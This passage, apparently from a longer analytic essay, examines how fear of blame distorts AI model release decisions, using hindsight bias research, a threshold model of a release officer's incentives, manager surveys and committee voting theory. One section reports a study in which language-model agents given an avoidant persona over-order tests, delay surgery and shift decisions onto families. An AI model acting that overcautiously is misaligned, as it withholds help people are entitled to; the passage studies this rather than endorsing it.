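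Researchers disagree more about vaccination. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decisions*, Connolly and Reb (2003) argued that the way earlier researchers had asked their questions exaggerated the bias. In their own experiments, they found no general preference for doing nothing. Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new studies that again found the bias, along with large differences between people. These results don't justify assuming that everyone judges a harmful release more harshly than a harmful refusal. The evidence supports a moderate tendency to do so, and neither side tested AI releases.

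Failing to act also protects people less from blame when they had a duty to act. The city in the drawbridge experiment had failed to hire an operator, and most of the students who knew about the flood still held it responsible. A developer that releases a model without an obvious safeguard could be blamed in the same way. People could describe its mistake as either releasing the model or leaving out the safeguard, and would probably condemn both.

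People can see withholding a model as an act rather than an omission if they already have the model or expect to get it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. Unlike people who never receive a model, those users knew what they had lost and who had taken it away. A developer that cancels an announced release, or cuts off a hospital that relies on a model, may face similar blame.

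Doing nothing can also seem worse than acting when things are already going badly. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret* (Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues, 2002), participants considered football coaches whose teams had just lost. They expected a coach who kept the same players and lost again to feel more regret than one who changed the team and lost. Regret isn't blame, but people would probably react similarly to an officer who withheld a tool that could help defend hospitals while criminals were already attacking them with another company's model. They would see the officer as passive rather than careful.

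### Who receives the blame

The person closest to an accident often gets more blame than their control over it justifies. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. The nearest human operator takes the moral and legal blame, while the technology and the company behind it keep their reputations.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company wasn't criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who was behind the wheel to take over if necessary, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she did bear blame, but they had also criticised Uber's safety culture.

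After an AI release, the person in the safety driver's position may be the engineer who ran the last test or a hospital worker who followed the model's advice. The responsible officer is a less obvious example of a moral crumple zone, because the officer could have stopped the release. But the officer can't control what millions of users do with the model, and may have relied on test results that others produced.

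Blame can also move up to the best-known person. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff recalls a book on the attack on Pearl Harbor that described how people blamed President Roosevelt and the Navy commander, Kimmel, for missing warnings buried among irrelevant signals. Similarly, the parents who sued over their son's death named Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, but left the other employees unnamed.

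Some people blame the AI system itself. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that this is more likely when a harm is hard to trace to a particular design decision. They worry that blaming the system lets engineers and executives escape scrutiny, and discuss a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth, an American insurer, used a faulty algorithm to deny patients care. UnitedHealth denies this and says human reviewers made the decisions. Killoran and Park think public anger at an algorithm can still help investigators. For example, complaints that nobody could overrule the algorithm suggest that the institution gave it too much authority.

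Their article makes an argument rather than reporting an experiment, and there is evidence that people sometimes blame a machine less than a person. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people about cars that a human and a computer controlled together. Participants put more blame on whichever one made a mistake, but when both did, they blamed the computer less. By analogy, an officer who made a small mistake might take much of the blame for a model's large one.

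Sharing a decision seems to reduce the blame on each person. In *Diffusion of Punishment in Collective Norm Violations*, Keshmirian and colleagues (2022) asked 1,002 people how severely to punish individuals who had caused a death alone or as part of a group. Participants assigned less punishment to a group member than to someone who acted alone, whether the death was deliberate or accidental. Being in a group made no difference to the punishment when an attempt to kill had failed. The researchers concluded that people see each group member as less of a cause of the harm.

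If the same is true of AI releases, each member of a deciding committee will face less blame than a lone officer who made the same choice. The committee's total blame could still be larger. For example, if each of five members received half the blame that the officer would, together they would receive two and a half times as much.

The members of a committee may not share the blame equally either. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers* (Duch, Przepiorka and Stevenson, 2015), a small group decided how to divide money with other people, who could then punish individual members for an unfair division. The recipients mostly punished the member who had proposed the division and the member with the most votes. An executive who proposes a release to a committee might therefore get most of the blame for it.

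### When a bad outcome is fair evidence

It can be right to change an estimate after learning what happened. Fischhoff imagines a judge who knows of four similar wars, two of which the Gurkas won. After hearing that the Gurkas won a fifth, the judge should raise the estimate of their chance of winning. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a reflection on the 1975 paper, describes the bias as a failure to realise how much an event has changed one's view. A developer that learns from the hospital break-in that its filters are weaker than it thought should raise its estimate for the next model. The developer would be wrong only if it concluded that the officer should have known this already.

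A bad outcome can also be evidence that someone was careless. Baron and Hershey accept this when the decider had information that the observer lacks, and they give space shuttle accidents as an example. Suppose that one release officer in five is careless, that careless officers' releases cause serious harm 5% of the time and careful officers' releases 1% of the time, and that all officers make the same number of releases. Of every 1,000 releases, careless officers would make 200, with 10 causing harm, and careful officers would make 800, with 8 causing harm. Careless officers would therefore be responsible for 10 of the 18 harmful releases, though they made only a fifth of all releases.

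Careless officers then account for 10 of the 18 harmful releases, or 56%. An observer who knows only that a release caused harm should raise the probability that the officer was careless from 20% to 56%. That is a good reason to investigate, but 44% of the officers under suspicion would have been careful. If carelessness only doubled the risk of harm, from 1% to 2%, the probability would rise to just 33%. Observers can infer less about an officer's care from the outcome when harm depends more on luck.

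If the observer then reads a full and honest record of what the officer knew and did, the break-in provides no further evidence about whether the officer was careless. Participants in the surgery experiments were in this position. They knew everything relevant that the physician knew, so their lower ratings after a death were a mistake.

People outside an AI company rarely have such a record. Baron and Hershey note that judging by outcomes makes particular sense when decision-makers have a motive to mislead people about what they knew. A company facing a lawsuit has that motive, so the public has some reason to be suspicious after a harmful release. The company could reduce that suspicion by publishing more of its reasoning before the release.

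In negligence cases, courts are supposed to judge how reasonable someone's conduct was at the time, but *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* argues that jurors who know the outcome find it very hard to take that point of view. The law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts treat outcomes inconsistently because they have never systematically considered when an outcome is useful evidence about the earlier risk or the quality of a decision.

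The trial over the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, shows how hard it can be to tell hindsight bias from a fair judgement. About 300 people died in the earthquake, and in 2012 a court sentenced six scientists and a former government official to six years in prison for manslaughter. Bernstein et al. (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, see hindsight bias in the verdict because the court expected the group to have known more than they could have. The trial judge, however, said he was not punishing them for failing to predict an earthquake. He faulted them for assessing the risk superficially and falsely reassuring the public, which they did before anyone knew the outcome. In 2014 an appeals court cleared the six scientists and cut the official's sentence to two years.

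## How expected blame changes one officer's decision

A release officer who expects people to judge a release by its outcome may reject a model that should be released. But the officer can lose something by refusing, such as a bonus or the goodwill of colleagues who want to launch. Whether the officer is too strict or too lax depends on how these personal losses compare with the public's potential gains and losses.

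### The officer's own threshold

A decider who weighs everyone's interests releases a model when the probability of serious harm, p, is below B/(B + H). A purely self-interested officer would use the same rule but replace the public's benefit, B, and harm, H, with the officer's own losses, b and K. The officer loses b from a false refusal, including any missed bonus, complaints from sales staff and the embarrassment of watching a rival succeed with a similar model. The officer loses K from a false approval, which could mean dismissal, a lawsuit or public condemnation.

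By releasing, the officer risks losing K with probability p. By refusing, the officer risks losing b with probability 1 − p. Releasing is the better choice for the officer when

pK < (1 − p)b,

which gives

p < b/(b + K).

Dividing the top and bottom by b turns the officer's threshold into 1/(1 + K/b), and the public's threshold likewise becomes 1/(1 + H/B). The officer is therefore too strict exactly when K/b is greater than H/B, and too lax when K/b is smaller.

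Having a lot to lose therefore doesn't by itself make an officer over-cautious. If the officer lost a hundredth as much as the public from either mistake, the two ratios would be equal and the officer would choose the right threshold. The officer chooses the wrong threshold when they feel a larger share of one loss than of the other. In the extreme case, where nobody ever minds a false refusal, b and the threshold are both zero, and the officer would refuse every model that carried any risk.

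### Three illustrative cases

All the values in these cases are illustrative. They use the same units as B, which is 1 throughout.

Suppose first that the harm H is 99, so the right threshold is 1%. The officer earns the same salary either way and few people would notice a refusal, so b is only 0.01. A harmful release would end the officer's career, so K is 9.9. The officer feels a tenth of the public's harm but only a hundredth of its benefit. The officer's threshold is therefore 0.01/9.91, or about 0.1%, which is ten times too strict. This officer would refuse the model from the hospital example, which has a 0.6% chance of serious harm, even though releasing it has an expected value to the public of 0.994 − 0.594, or 0.4.

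Now suppose the decision is made by an executive whom the company rewards for launches. H is still 99, but b is 0.1. The executive could blame an accident on the staff who tested the model, so K is only 0.99. The threshold becomes 0.1/1.09, or about 9%, which is about nine times as high as it should be. The executive would release a model with a 5% chance of serious harm, at an expected loss to the public of 4.

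The third officer resembles the first, with b at 0.01, but the model could cause a catastrophe with a harm of 1,000,000, so the right threshold is about one in a million. The officer's personal loss, K, can't grow in proportion to the harm, because a person can lose only so much and a large enough catastrophe might leave few people in a position to blame anyone. If K is capped at 10, the officer's threshold is 0.01/10.01, or about 0.1% again, which is roughly a thousand times too high. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the officer would still release the model, although the expected harm to the public is 100 and the expected benefit is about 1.

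Fear of blame can therefore make the same officer too strict about an embarrassing accident and too lax about a catastrophe. If b is 0.01 and K is 10, the officer goes from too strict to too lax once the harm exceeds 1,000.

### What the simple model leaves out

K depends on whether anyone connects the harm to the officer. Suppose the first officer would lose 9.9 if blamed, but investigators trace only one harmful release in ten to the person who approved it. The expected loss falls to 0.99 and the officer's threshold rises to 1%, which happens to be the right threshold. The same officer could be too strict about a break-in with an obvious cause and much less strict about damage that nobody can trace to one model.

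K also depends on what people blame officers for. If people condemned only releases above the 1% threshold, an officer who released a model at 0.6% would have no blame to fear, so the threat of blame wouldn't make the decision worse. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that people don't limit blame in this way.

The largest omission is that officers usually care about other people. Suppose an officer gives the public's benefit and harm a tenth of the weight of their own losses. The threshold becomes

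(b + 0.1B)/(b + 0.1B + K + 0.1H).

| Case | Right threshold | Officer who counts only personal losses | Officer who also gives the public a tenth of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little credit for releasing, career at risk | 1% | 0.1% | 0.55% |
| Rewarded for launches | 1% | 9% | 1.8% |
| Possible catastrophe | 1 in a million | 1,000 in a million | 1.1 in a million |

Some concern for others brings the first two deciders much closer to the right threshold, though the first is still about twice as strict as they should be and the second nearly twice as lax. In the third case it corrects almost the whole error, because even a tenth of the catastrophe's harm is far larger than anything that could happen to the officer personally. Officers who are careful about catastrophes are therefore motivated mostly by concern for others, and fear of blame adds very little. But this depends on the officer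 believing the estimate of H, because an officer who privately considers the catastrophe unrealistic won't be held back by either concern for others or fear of blame.

### How often managers protect themselves

People make a defensive decision when they choose an option they think is worse for their organisation because it protects them from blame. The first officer does this by refusing to release the hospital model despite knowing that release would be better. The best guide to how common such decisions are among AI developers is how often managers elsewhere admit to making them, because there are no comparable figures for AI developers themselves.

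For *C. Y. A.* (2018), Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They explained what a defensive decision was and asked how many of each manager's ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. About 80% reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions had been defensive. Managers at every level of the hierarchy gave similar answers.

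The managers also described 298 defensive decisions, but few resemble the decision of an officer who fears a public scandal. In 35% of the examples, the manager wanted to avoid a conflict with colleagues or subordinates, and in 19% the manager gave in to pressure from superiors. One manager kept a senior employee in the team despite expecting serious trouble. Sixteen months later, some services had stalled and other staff were looking for new jobs. Another hired an internal candidate over a better outsider because superiors wanted it. Most of the managers didn't regard legal consequences as an important reason.

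If AI developers are similar, a release officer may worry less about newspapers and courts than about colleagues, many of whom will want the model released. An officer who dislikes conflict might then approve a model despite thinking the company should hold it back, which would also be a defensive decision.

Artinger and colleagues make a similar point about investors before the 2008 financial crisis. A manager who thought an investment was overvalued could still buy it because everyone else was buying, exposing the company to more risk. If the investment failed, the manager was protected from blame because the rest of the industry had made the same mistake. A developer's executives could get the same protection by releasing a dangerous model soon after their competitors released similar ones.

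In the German survey, managers reported fewer defensive decisions if their teams treated failures as something to learn from rather than looking for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31). The team's attitude to failure, job satisfaction, age and everything else the survey measured together explained only about 13% of the differences between managers. The survey can't show which came first. A blaming team may make its manager defensive, but a manager who made defensive decisions might describe the team as blaming to excuse them.

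The figure of 2.5 in 10 could be too low or too high. People may not admit to putting themselves first, even anonymously. Managers also had to pass the invitation to their subordinates, and those who expected bad results may not have done so. For both reasons, the researchers consider their estimate conservative. But their question began by telling managers that defensive decisions are frequent, which could have led some to report more of them. It also asked about decisions with a defensive "component", so some managers may have counted decisions in which self-protection played a part but didn't change the choice.

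*Defensive decision making* (Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues, 2021) introduced a two-part questionnaire to measure the habit more precisely. One part measures how willing people are to make risky decisions, and the other measures how much they avoid such decisions, for example by leaving them to others or to senior management. The researchers surveyed 187 UK residents twice, six weeks apart. Those who had felt safe to take risks and admit mistakes in their teams (psychologists call this psychological safety) avoided fewer decisions, while those who feared losing their jobs avoided more. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.2 in size.

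A developer that gave its staff this questionnaire couldn't distinguish defensive employees from those who are cautious for the company's sake. Someone who agrees with a statement such as "I try to avoid risky decisions" may believe that avoiding them is best for the company. That person is cautious, perhaps too cautious, but not defensive.

*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence about causes because it reports an experiment, in which 315 managers in a large organisation responded to different scenarios. Managers chose more defensively when the team in the scenario lacked psychological safety and the leader also lacked authenticity. Either a safe team or an authentic leader prevented this increase, and having both did not reduce defensive choices further. The researchers also estimated that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities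 worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. They call this a first estimate, and it would be a mistake to apply it to an AI developer, where a single false refusal or false approval could matter more than a year of ordinary decisions.

### Rank and the fear of scrutiny

Many laboratory experiments have found that giving people more authority makes them bolder, but researchers who study real emergencies have often found the opposite. They suspect that laboratory tasks leave out accountability, since participants don't have to answer for a bad choice.

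*Avoidant authority* (Shortland, McCusker and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 234 US soldiers. Each soldier made two decisions in each of eight emergencies, five military and three civilian. Each decision was between an option that made progress towards the goal and one that avoided any action that might hurt someone, and either could turn out badly. The researchers told the soldiers to imagine being either a company commander or a battalion commander, the higher of the two ranks.

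Soldiers found the decisions harder when they had the higher rank, though the difference was only just statistically significant. The higher rank did not make them significantly more likely to choose the avoidant option. They were more likely to choose it when they said they felt more powerful, but only in the military scenarios. Each extra point on a 100-point scale of felt power was associated with about 0.7% higher odds of an avoidant choice, so a soldier who felt 20 points more powerful than usual had about 15% higher odds.

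This is weak evidence that power makes people avoid decisions. The researchers assigned the ranks at random but not the feelings of power, so something else about a scenario could have affected both the feelings and the choices. The higher rank also made soldiers feel significantly more powerful in only four of the eight scenarios. Shortland and colleagues suggest accountability as the explanation, but they didn't vary it. A company that appoints a responsible officer changes both the person's authority and their exposure to blame, and this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of the blame.

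Mental health staff have described that exposure. *Risks to the clinician of risk management* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) analysed six group discussions held in 2017 with 38 staff of one National Health Service trust in England. The staff had to decide whether to admit people in crisis to a psychiatric hospital. If they sent someone home who then died by suicide, a coroner might examine their decision in public.

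The groups repeatedly raised blame, although nobody had asked them specifically about it. The researchers counted 64 mentions of consequences that staff remembered or expected. Of these, 60 were negative and 52 affected the staff themselves rather than patients or anyone else. One psychiatrist described deciding more slowly and starting to say "no to a lot of things". Another participant admitted to writing "reams and reams of paperwork that probably isn't warranted" when uneasy about a decision.

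Admitting the patient did not fully protect staff either. They saw an admission as a failure, partly because their services existed to keep people out of hospital, and some thought a stay could make certain patients less able to cope. In the model's terms, b was well above zero. If an AI developer's staff take pride in getting useful models to people, that pride could create a similar pressure against refusing a release, even without bonuses.

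The discussions show what staff at one trust feared, but Challinor and colleagues could not determine how much that fear changed whom the staff admitted. Participants who disagreed that blame was a problem may also have kept quiet in front of their coworkers.

### A simulated hospital with an avoidant chair

The best way to measure how much a leader's attitude changes a decision would be to give the same group the same evidence under different leaders. This is nearly impossible with people, because they remember the case, but easy with language models. In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) simulated a spinal surgery department with seven AI agents, who discussed 20 published cases of a condition in which worn bones and discs in the neck press on the spinal cord.

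Five of the agents reported on the patient and the risks. The researchers generated these reports once per case and reused them word for word, so the evidence stayed the same within each case. A deputy then discussed the options, and a chair decided whether to operate now, order more tests first, treat the patient without surgery or postpone the decision. The researchers varied only the prompts that described how the chair should behave and how the deputy should respond to the chair.

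In one version, the prompt gave the avoidant chair rules to magnify risks, seek further evidence, prefer treatment without surgery and shift the weight of the decision onto the patient's family wherever possible. In another version, the prompt described only personality traits and didn't mention tests, surgery or families. This chair was anxious, feared complaints more than it wanted the best result, and thought first about who would be held responsible.

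| | No persona | Avoidant rules | Avoidant traits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate now | 57% | 2% | 15% |
| Order tests first | 42% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Average number of tests ordered | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Surgery still planned, now or later | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| Family involved in the decision | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |

With the rules, the chair almost never chose immediate surgery. It mostly ordered more tests, and chose treatment without surgery in only 3% of runs, even though its rules favoured that option.

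Much of that result could come from models following instructions, since a model told to seek further evidence will probably order tests. The traits-only prompt didn't include an instruction to order tests, yet describing a chair who feared blame cut immediate surgery from 57% to 15%. However, when there was no explicit instruction to pass the decision to the family, the models mostly stopped doing so. Bai and colleagues suggest that training may make models less likely to give up responsibility. People have had no such training, so a human chair with the same fears might pass on the decision more often.

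The avoidant chair with rules also made the same decision in all three runs in 90% of cases, compared with 50% for the chair without a persona. But because it nearly always ordered tests, its three runs would have matched by chance in about 86% of cases. A release officer who delays every model would look consistent for the same reason, and that consistency wouldn't show outsiders that the officer was judging carefully.

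The simulation also does not show that the avoidant decisions were wrong. In one case, a 75-year-old man had trouble walking, and scans suggested both pressure on his spinal cord and a build-up of fluid in his brain. The real surgeons operated on his neck first. He kept getting worse for the next year, until a repeat test pointed to the fluid and doctors drained it with a shunt. More tests at the start might have helped him.

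The results for the avoidant chair held up when the researchers reworded the rules and when they used a second model for the chair and deputy, but they checked this on only ten cases. They always changed the chair's and deputy's prompts together, so some of the effect may come from the deputy. The larger problem is that a language model has no career to lose. It has learned from human writing how anxious doctors behave, or how people say they behave, and the published cases may have been in its training data. The simulation can suggest what to look for in people, but it can't show how many would act this way or how strongly. The researchers predict that in real hospitals, a chair's style will affect the number of tests and the time to surgery more than whether the patient has surgery.

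### What over-caution looks like

If the same is true of AI developers, outright refusals will be a poor measure of over-caution. An officer who fears blame has several options short of refusal, each of which is sometimes the right choice.

Delay is the easiest choice to defend, because the officer hasn't refused anything. Suppose a model would bring its benefit of 1 evenly over two years, before something better replaced it. If the model is safe, the public loses 0.25 from a six-month delay, but the first officer loses only 0.0025. After four such delays the whole benefit is gone, although nobody decided to withhold the model. In *Defensive Administration*, Battini and Decarolis describe public officials who similarly avoid acting because they fear a personal loss. They contrast this with the danger that officials will serve private interests, which much of administrative law is meant to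 counter.

An extra test is worth running when a plausible result would change the decision. If the officer only wants it on record, the test is defensive. Suppose a model has a 0.05% chance of serious harm, low enough that even the first officer would release it. Suppose also that one more test can't change that estimate and would use up a tenth of the model's benefit, but that having run it would halve the blame after an accident. The public loses about 0.1 from the test. The officer loses 0.001 but avoids an expected 0.0025 in blame, and so orders it. Artinger and colleagues describe managers who hire consultants after deciding, so that they have someone to blame if the plan fails. A developer could commission an outside evaluation for the same reason.

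Limited access can be over-cautious even though it is a compromise. In the earlier example, it was the best choice when the risk was between about 0.6% and 4.8%. If limiting access reduces the first officer's personal stakes in the same proportions as the public's, both boundaries fall to about a tenth of those values. The officer then gives a model with a 0.3% risk only to vetted users, although everyone should have it, and withholds a model with a 2% risk that vetted users should have. The officer may be even stricter if harm to one identifiable victim would bring full blame however few people had access.

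Finally, the officer can pass the decision upward. This is sensible if a superior knows more or has to approve the release anyway, but it also moves most of the blame to someone else. The decision won't necessarily be more cautious. At an AI developer the superior is often the chief executive, who answers to investors, has more to gain from a launch and may see only a summary of the evidence. A nervous officer who refers a borderline model upward could therefore get a less cautious decision than they would have made themselves. If the officer puts their doubts in writing, though, the chief executive may prefer to send the model back for more tests.

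## What changes when a committee votes or advises

An AI developer can give release decisions to a committee that votes on them, or leave them with one officer who takes advice. The choice affects how many honest mistakes get through and who takes the blame for them. Researchers have studied these effects in mathematical models, laboratory games and governments, so what follows about AI developers is inference.

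### Counting votes

Suppose a release committee has five members, each of whom, deciding alone, would refuse 20% of safe models and approve 20% of dangerous ones. If they make their mistakes independently, the committee's error rates depend on how many members must approve a release.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out how such a committee performs under different voting rules. A committee of five that decides by majority refuses a safe model when at least three members misjudge it, which happens about 5.8% of the time (5.12% for exactly three, 0.64% for four and 0.03% for five). If one objection blocks release, the committee approves a safe model only when all five members judge it correctly, which happens 33% of the time (0.8^5), so it refuses the other 67%. In return, it approves a dangerous model only when all five misjudge it, about 0.03%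 of the time.

| Who decides | Safe models wrongly refused | Dangerous models wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 20% | 20% |
| Committee, all five must approve | 67% | 0.03% |
| Committee, four must approve | 26% | 0.7% |
| Committee, three must approve | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Committee, two must approve | 0.7% | 26% |
| Committee, one must approve | 0.03% | 67% |

A majority makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than one officer. The other rules reduce one kind further by allowing more of the other.

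Sah and Stiglitz prove that a simple majority is the best rule if members are equally likely to make either mistake and if accepting every project without review would break even on average. When a safe release brings the public a benefit of 1 and a dangerous one a net harm of 99, the second condition holds if 1% of the models that reach the committee are dangerous. A single officer who is wrong a fifth of the time would then produce an average gain of 0.59 per model, and a majority vote would produce 0.88. A committee that any member can block would almost never approve a dangerous model, but its average gain would be only 0.32.

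A stricter rule makes sense when more of the models are dangerous. An approval from a member who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds that a model is safe by four, and an objection divides them by four. Four approvals and one objection therefore multiply the odds by 64. Release is worthwhile only when the odds that the model is safe are at least 99 to 1, so a single objection should block it only if the odds were below about 1.5 to 1 before anyone voted, which means that more than about 39% of the models reaching the committee are dangerous. Between about 4% and 39%, the best rule is four approvals out of five.

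Adding members also changes how strict a committee is. If the developer enlarges the committee from five members to seven but still requires three approvals, false approvals rise from 5.8% to about 15%. If one objection is enough to block release, adding the same two members raises false refusals from 67% to 79%. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of required approvals rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added.

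They also consider a hierarchy, in which each manager sees only the projects that the managers below have approved. It makes the same mistakes as a committee that needs unanimous approval, but it needs fewer reviews because senior people don't review what junior people have rejected. A developer whose releases need five successive signatures would therefore be as strict as one with a five-member committee in which any member can veto a release, perhaps without noticing. The executive who signs last would never see the safe models that others had stopped.

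### Shared mistakes

Members who read the same test results won't make independent mistakes. Suppose that for half of the models, all five members rely on one report and reach the same judgement, which is wrong 20% of the time. For the other half, they judge independently as before.

| Rule | Safe models wrongly refused | Dangerous models wrongly approved |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, independent mistakes | 5.8% | 5.8% |
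| Majority, half shared | 13% | 13% |
| One objection blocks, independent mistakes | 67% | 0.03% |
| One objection blocks, half shared | 44% | 10% |

Shared mistakes have the greatest effect on the rule that looked safest, where one objection blocks release. Under that rule, they make the committee about 300 times as likely to approve a dangerous model, so a developer that relied on the original 0.03% would badly overestimate its protection. Giving one member separate evidence, such as an outside test, would help more than adding another member who reads the same report.

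### Voting according to what others know

Members may also vote against their own judgement, even if they want only what is best for the public. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, explain why with a model of juries that must be unanimous to convict. A juror's vote to convict changes the verdict only if every other juror also votes to convict, so a careful juror decides how to vote by assuming that the others have all done so. If eleven others have all seen signs of guilt, the juror's own doubts are probably mistaken, and the juror votes to convict despite them. When many jurors reason this way, the group can no longer tell from their votes what each of them thinks.

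The same can happen in a five-member release committee where one objection blocks a release. Suppose again that 1% of models are dangerous, and that one member has doubts about a model. That member's vote matters only if the other four approve. If those four voted honestly, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 0.016%, even counting the member's own doubts. That is far below the 1% threshold, so the member has a good reason to approve.

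Not everyone can reason like this, because four approvals would then be no evidence that a model is safe. In the voting model's equilibrium, where no member can do better by voting differently, members with doubts approve about 56% of the time. A five-member committee then approves 11% of dangerous models and refuses 37% of safe ones. Both error rates are higher than the 5.8% under majority rule with honest voting. With twelve members, the committee would approve about 14% of dangerous models, which fits Feddersen and Pesendorfer's finding that larger juries can convict more innocent people.

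*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that real jurors can talk to each other, and that a jury that can't agree ends in a mistrial rather than an acquittal. Accounting for either makes honest voting more reasonable and unanimity more attractive. Release committees resemble Coughlan's juries because members can discuss their doubts and a deadlock usually leads to more tests. But members may not share everything they know. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002), Feddersen suggests that unanimity encourages discussion less than some people had thought.

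Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that many people voted to convict against their own evidence when the verdict had to be unanimous. The theory also predicted that larger groups would convict more innocent people, but they did not. A release committee with a veto is probably less protective than the simple arithmetic implies, but more protective than the strategic model implies.

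### Dividing the blame

These calculations leave out members' fear of blame. In the earlier example, an officer who would lose 0.01 from a false refusal and 9.9 from a harmful release had a personal threshold of about 0.1%, ten times stricter than the right one. If five committee members replace that officer and each bears a fifth of both losses, each would lose 0.002 from a false refusal and 1.98 from a harmful release. The second loss is still 990 times the first, so each member's threshold is still about 0.1%.

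Sharing blame therefore doesn't by itself make anyone bolder, but it gives each member less reason to work hard on the decision. If members read the evidence less carefully and misjudge 30% of models instead of 20%, a majority will be wrong 16% of the time, not much better than the 20% for one careful officer. If they misjudge a third of models, the majority will be wrong 21% of the time, slightly worse than the officer.

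A member becomes less cautious only if blame shrinks by a larger proportion than the penalty for refusing. If each member bears a fifth of the blame but colleagues complain to every member as loudly as they would have complained to one officer, the threshold rises to about 0.5%. Members become stricter if the penalty shrinks more than the blame does. If nobody complains about a refusal once a committee has made it, and each member's penalty for refusing falls to 0.001 as a result, the threshold is only 0.05%.

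Sharing blame can improve the judgement of committee members who also care about the public. An officer who gave the public's benefit and harm a tenth of the weight of their own losses had a threshold of 0.55%. If members share the personal losses equally but each still cares as much about the public, their threshold rises to 0.85%, closer to the correct 1%, because their careers matter less relative to the public. But members might also feel less responsible for the public, since each has only one vote.

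#### What people do in groups

El Zein and Bahrami (2020), in *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, tested how people make choices when they can share responsibility for them. In two online experiments, with 125 and 496 participants, people chose between pairs of lotteries over 48 rounds. Before each round, they decided whether to choose alone or cast one of five votes in a majority decision. Afterwards they saw what both lotteries had paid.

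Participants who had decided alone were more likely to join a group after a bad result than after a good one, and the worse the result, the more likely they were to switch. However, about half of the participants almost always decided alone or almost always in a group, whatever the result. If release officers react similarly, some will ask for a committee after a harmful release, while others will want to keep deciding alone.

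People who voted in a group also chose less carefully. Their choices depended less on which lottery paid more on average and less on which choice they might regret more, although the weaker effect of regret was clear only in the larger experiment. The model predicts this pattern if blame and credit shrink together. El Zein and Bahrami suggest that people in groups may make less effort.

The experiments provide weaker evidence about public blame, because the other voters were recordings of earlier participants and nobody outside the group judged the result. Participants also chose when to join, so they may have joined in rounds when they were already paying less attention.

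A smaller experiment suggests that sharing may reduce blame more than credit. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami (2022) recorded the brain activity of 40 people as they gambled alone, with one partner or in a group of five, or as someone else chose for them. Participants felt less responsible when they decided with others. But when a shared decision turned out well, they reported feeling more responsible, which the researchers interpret as a chance to claim credit.

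If committee members expect to feel proud of successful releases but not guilty about harmful ones, they will be less cautious than a lone officer. But these participants rated their own responsibility, and outsiders may see it differently. The gambles were also rigged so that half succeeded regardless of what anyone chose.

In the main experiment of *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (Falk, Neuber and Szech, 2020), people could take money in return for agreeing to have a mouse killed. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, all of which died if at least one member agreed. A significantly larger share of people agreed in the groups.

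In the groups, a person's refusal saved the mice only if all seven others refused too. If each of the seven had a 50% chance of refusing, all of them would refuse less than 1% of the time. People could therefore tell themselves that the mice would probably die anyway. They would have less of an excuse in a committee that decides by majority, where one member's vote is more likely to matter.

When any committee member can block a release, the same excuse makes it easier to refuse. Suppose a model is safe and each of four other members independently has a 20% chance of objecting. The chance that at least one of them blocks the release is then 59%, so a fifth member who objects out of fear usually doesn't change the outcome and may feel little responsibility for the lost benefit. Falk and colleagues tested the willingness to do harm, so the idea that people also become careless about refusing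 is a guess.

#### Who could have stopped it

In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) use logic to analyze how responsibility is divided. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, that person could have guaranteed a different one whatever anyone else did. They prove that when people act in turn, knowing what the others have already done, a procedure can avoid making two people responsible for the same outcome only if it always ends up giving one person the power to decide alone.

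Suppose a release needs the approval of two executives in turn. If both approve and the model does harm, both are responsible, because either could have stopped it. If the first wrongly refuses, neither is responsible under this definition, because neither could have guaranteed a release alone. The first could only have passed the model to the second, who might have refused it anyway.

A secret majority vote has a different problem, which Naumov and Tao's theorem doesn't cover. No member of a five-person committee can guarantee any result alone, so by this definition nobody is responsible for it, though most people would still blame the members who voted for a harmful release. The definition helps explain why a developer might prefer one responsible officer if it wants someone to answer for every refusal as well as every release.

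### Secret and published votes

Committee members may want to look competent as well as avoid blame. In *On Committees of Experts* (2007), Visser and Swank analysed a committee whose members want to make a good decision but also to appear well informed to outsiders. Skilled members tend to judge correctly and therefore agree, so outsiders take disagreement as a sign that some members are less skilled. The committee therefore presents a united front, even if its members disagreed in private.

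Visser and Swank also predict that such members will be drawn to the less conventional decision. If everyone expects a committee to reject a project, it needs strong evidence to approve it, so an approval makes its members look well informed. In AI, this could encourage members to refuse a release if their committee normally approves them, or to approve one if it is known for refusing.

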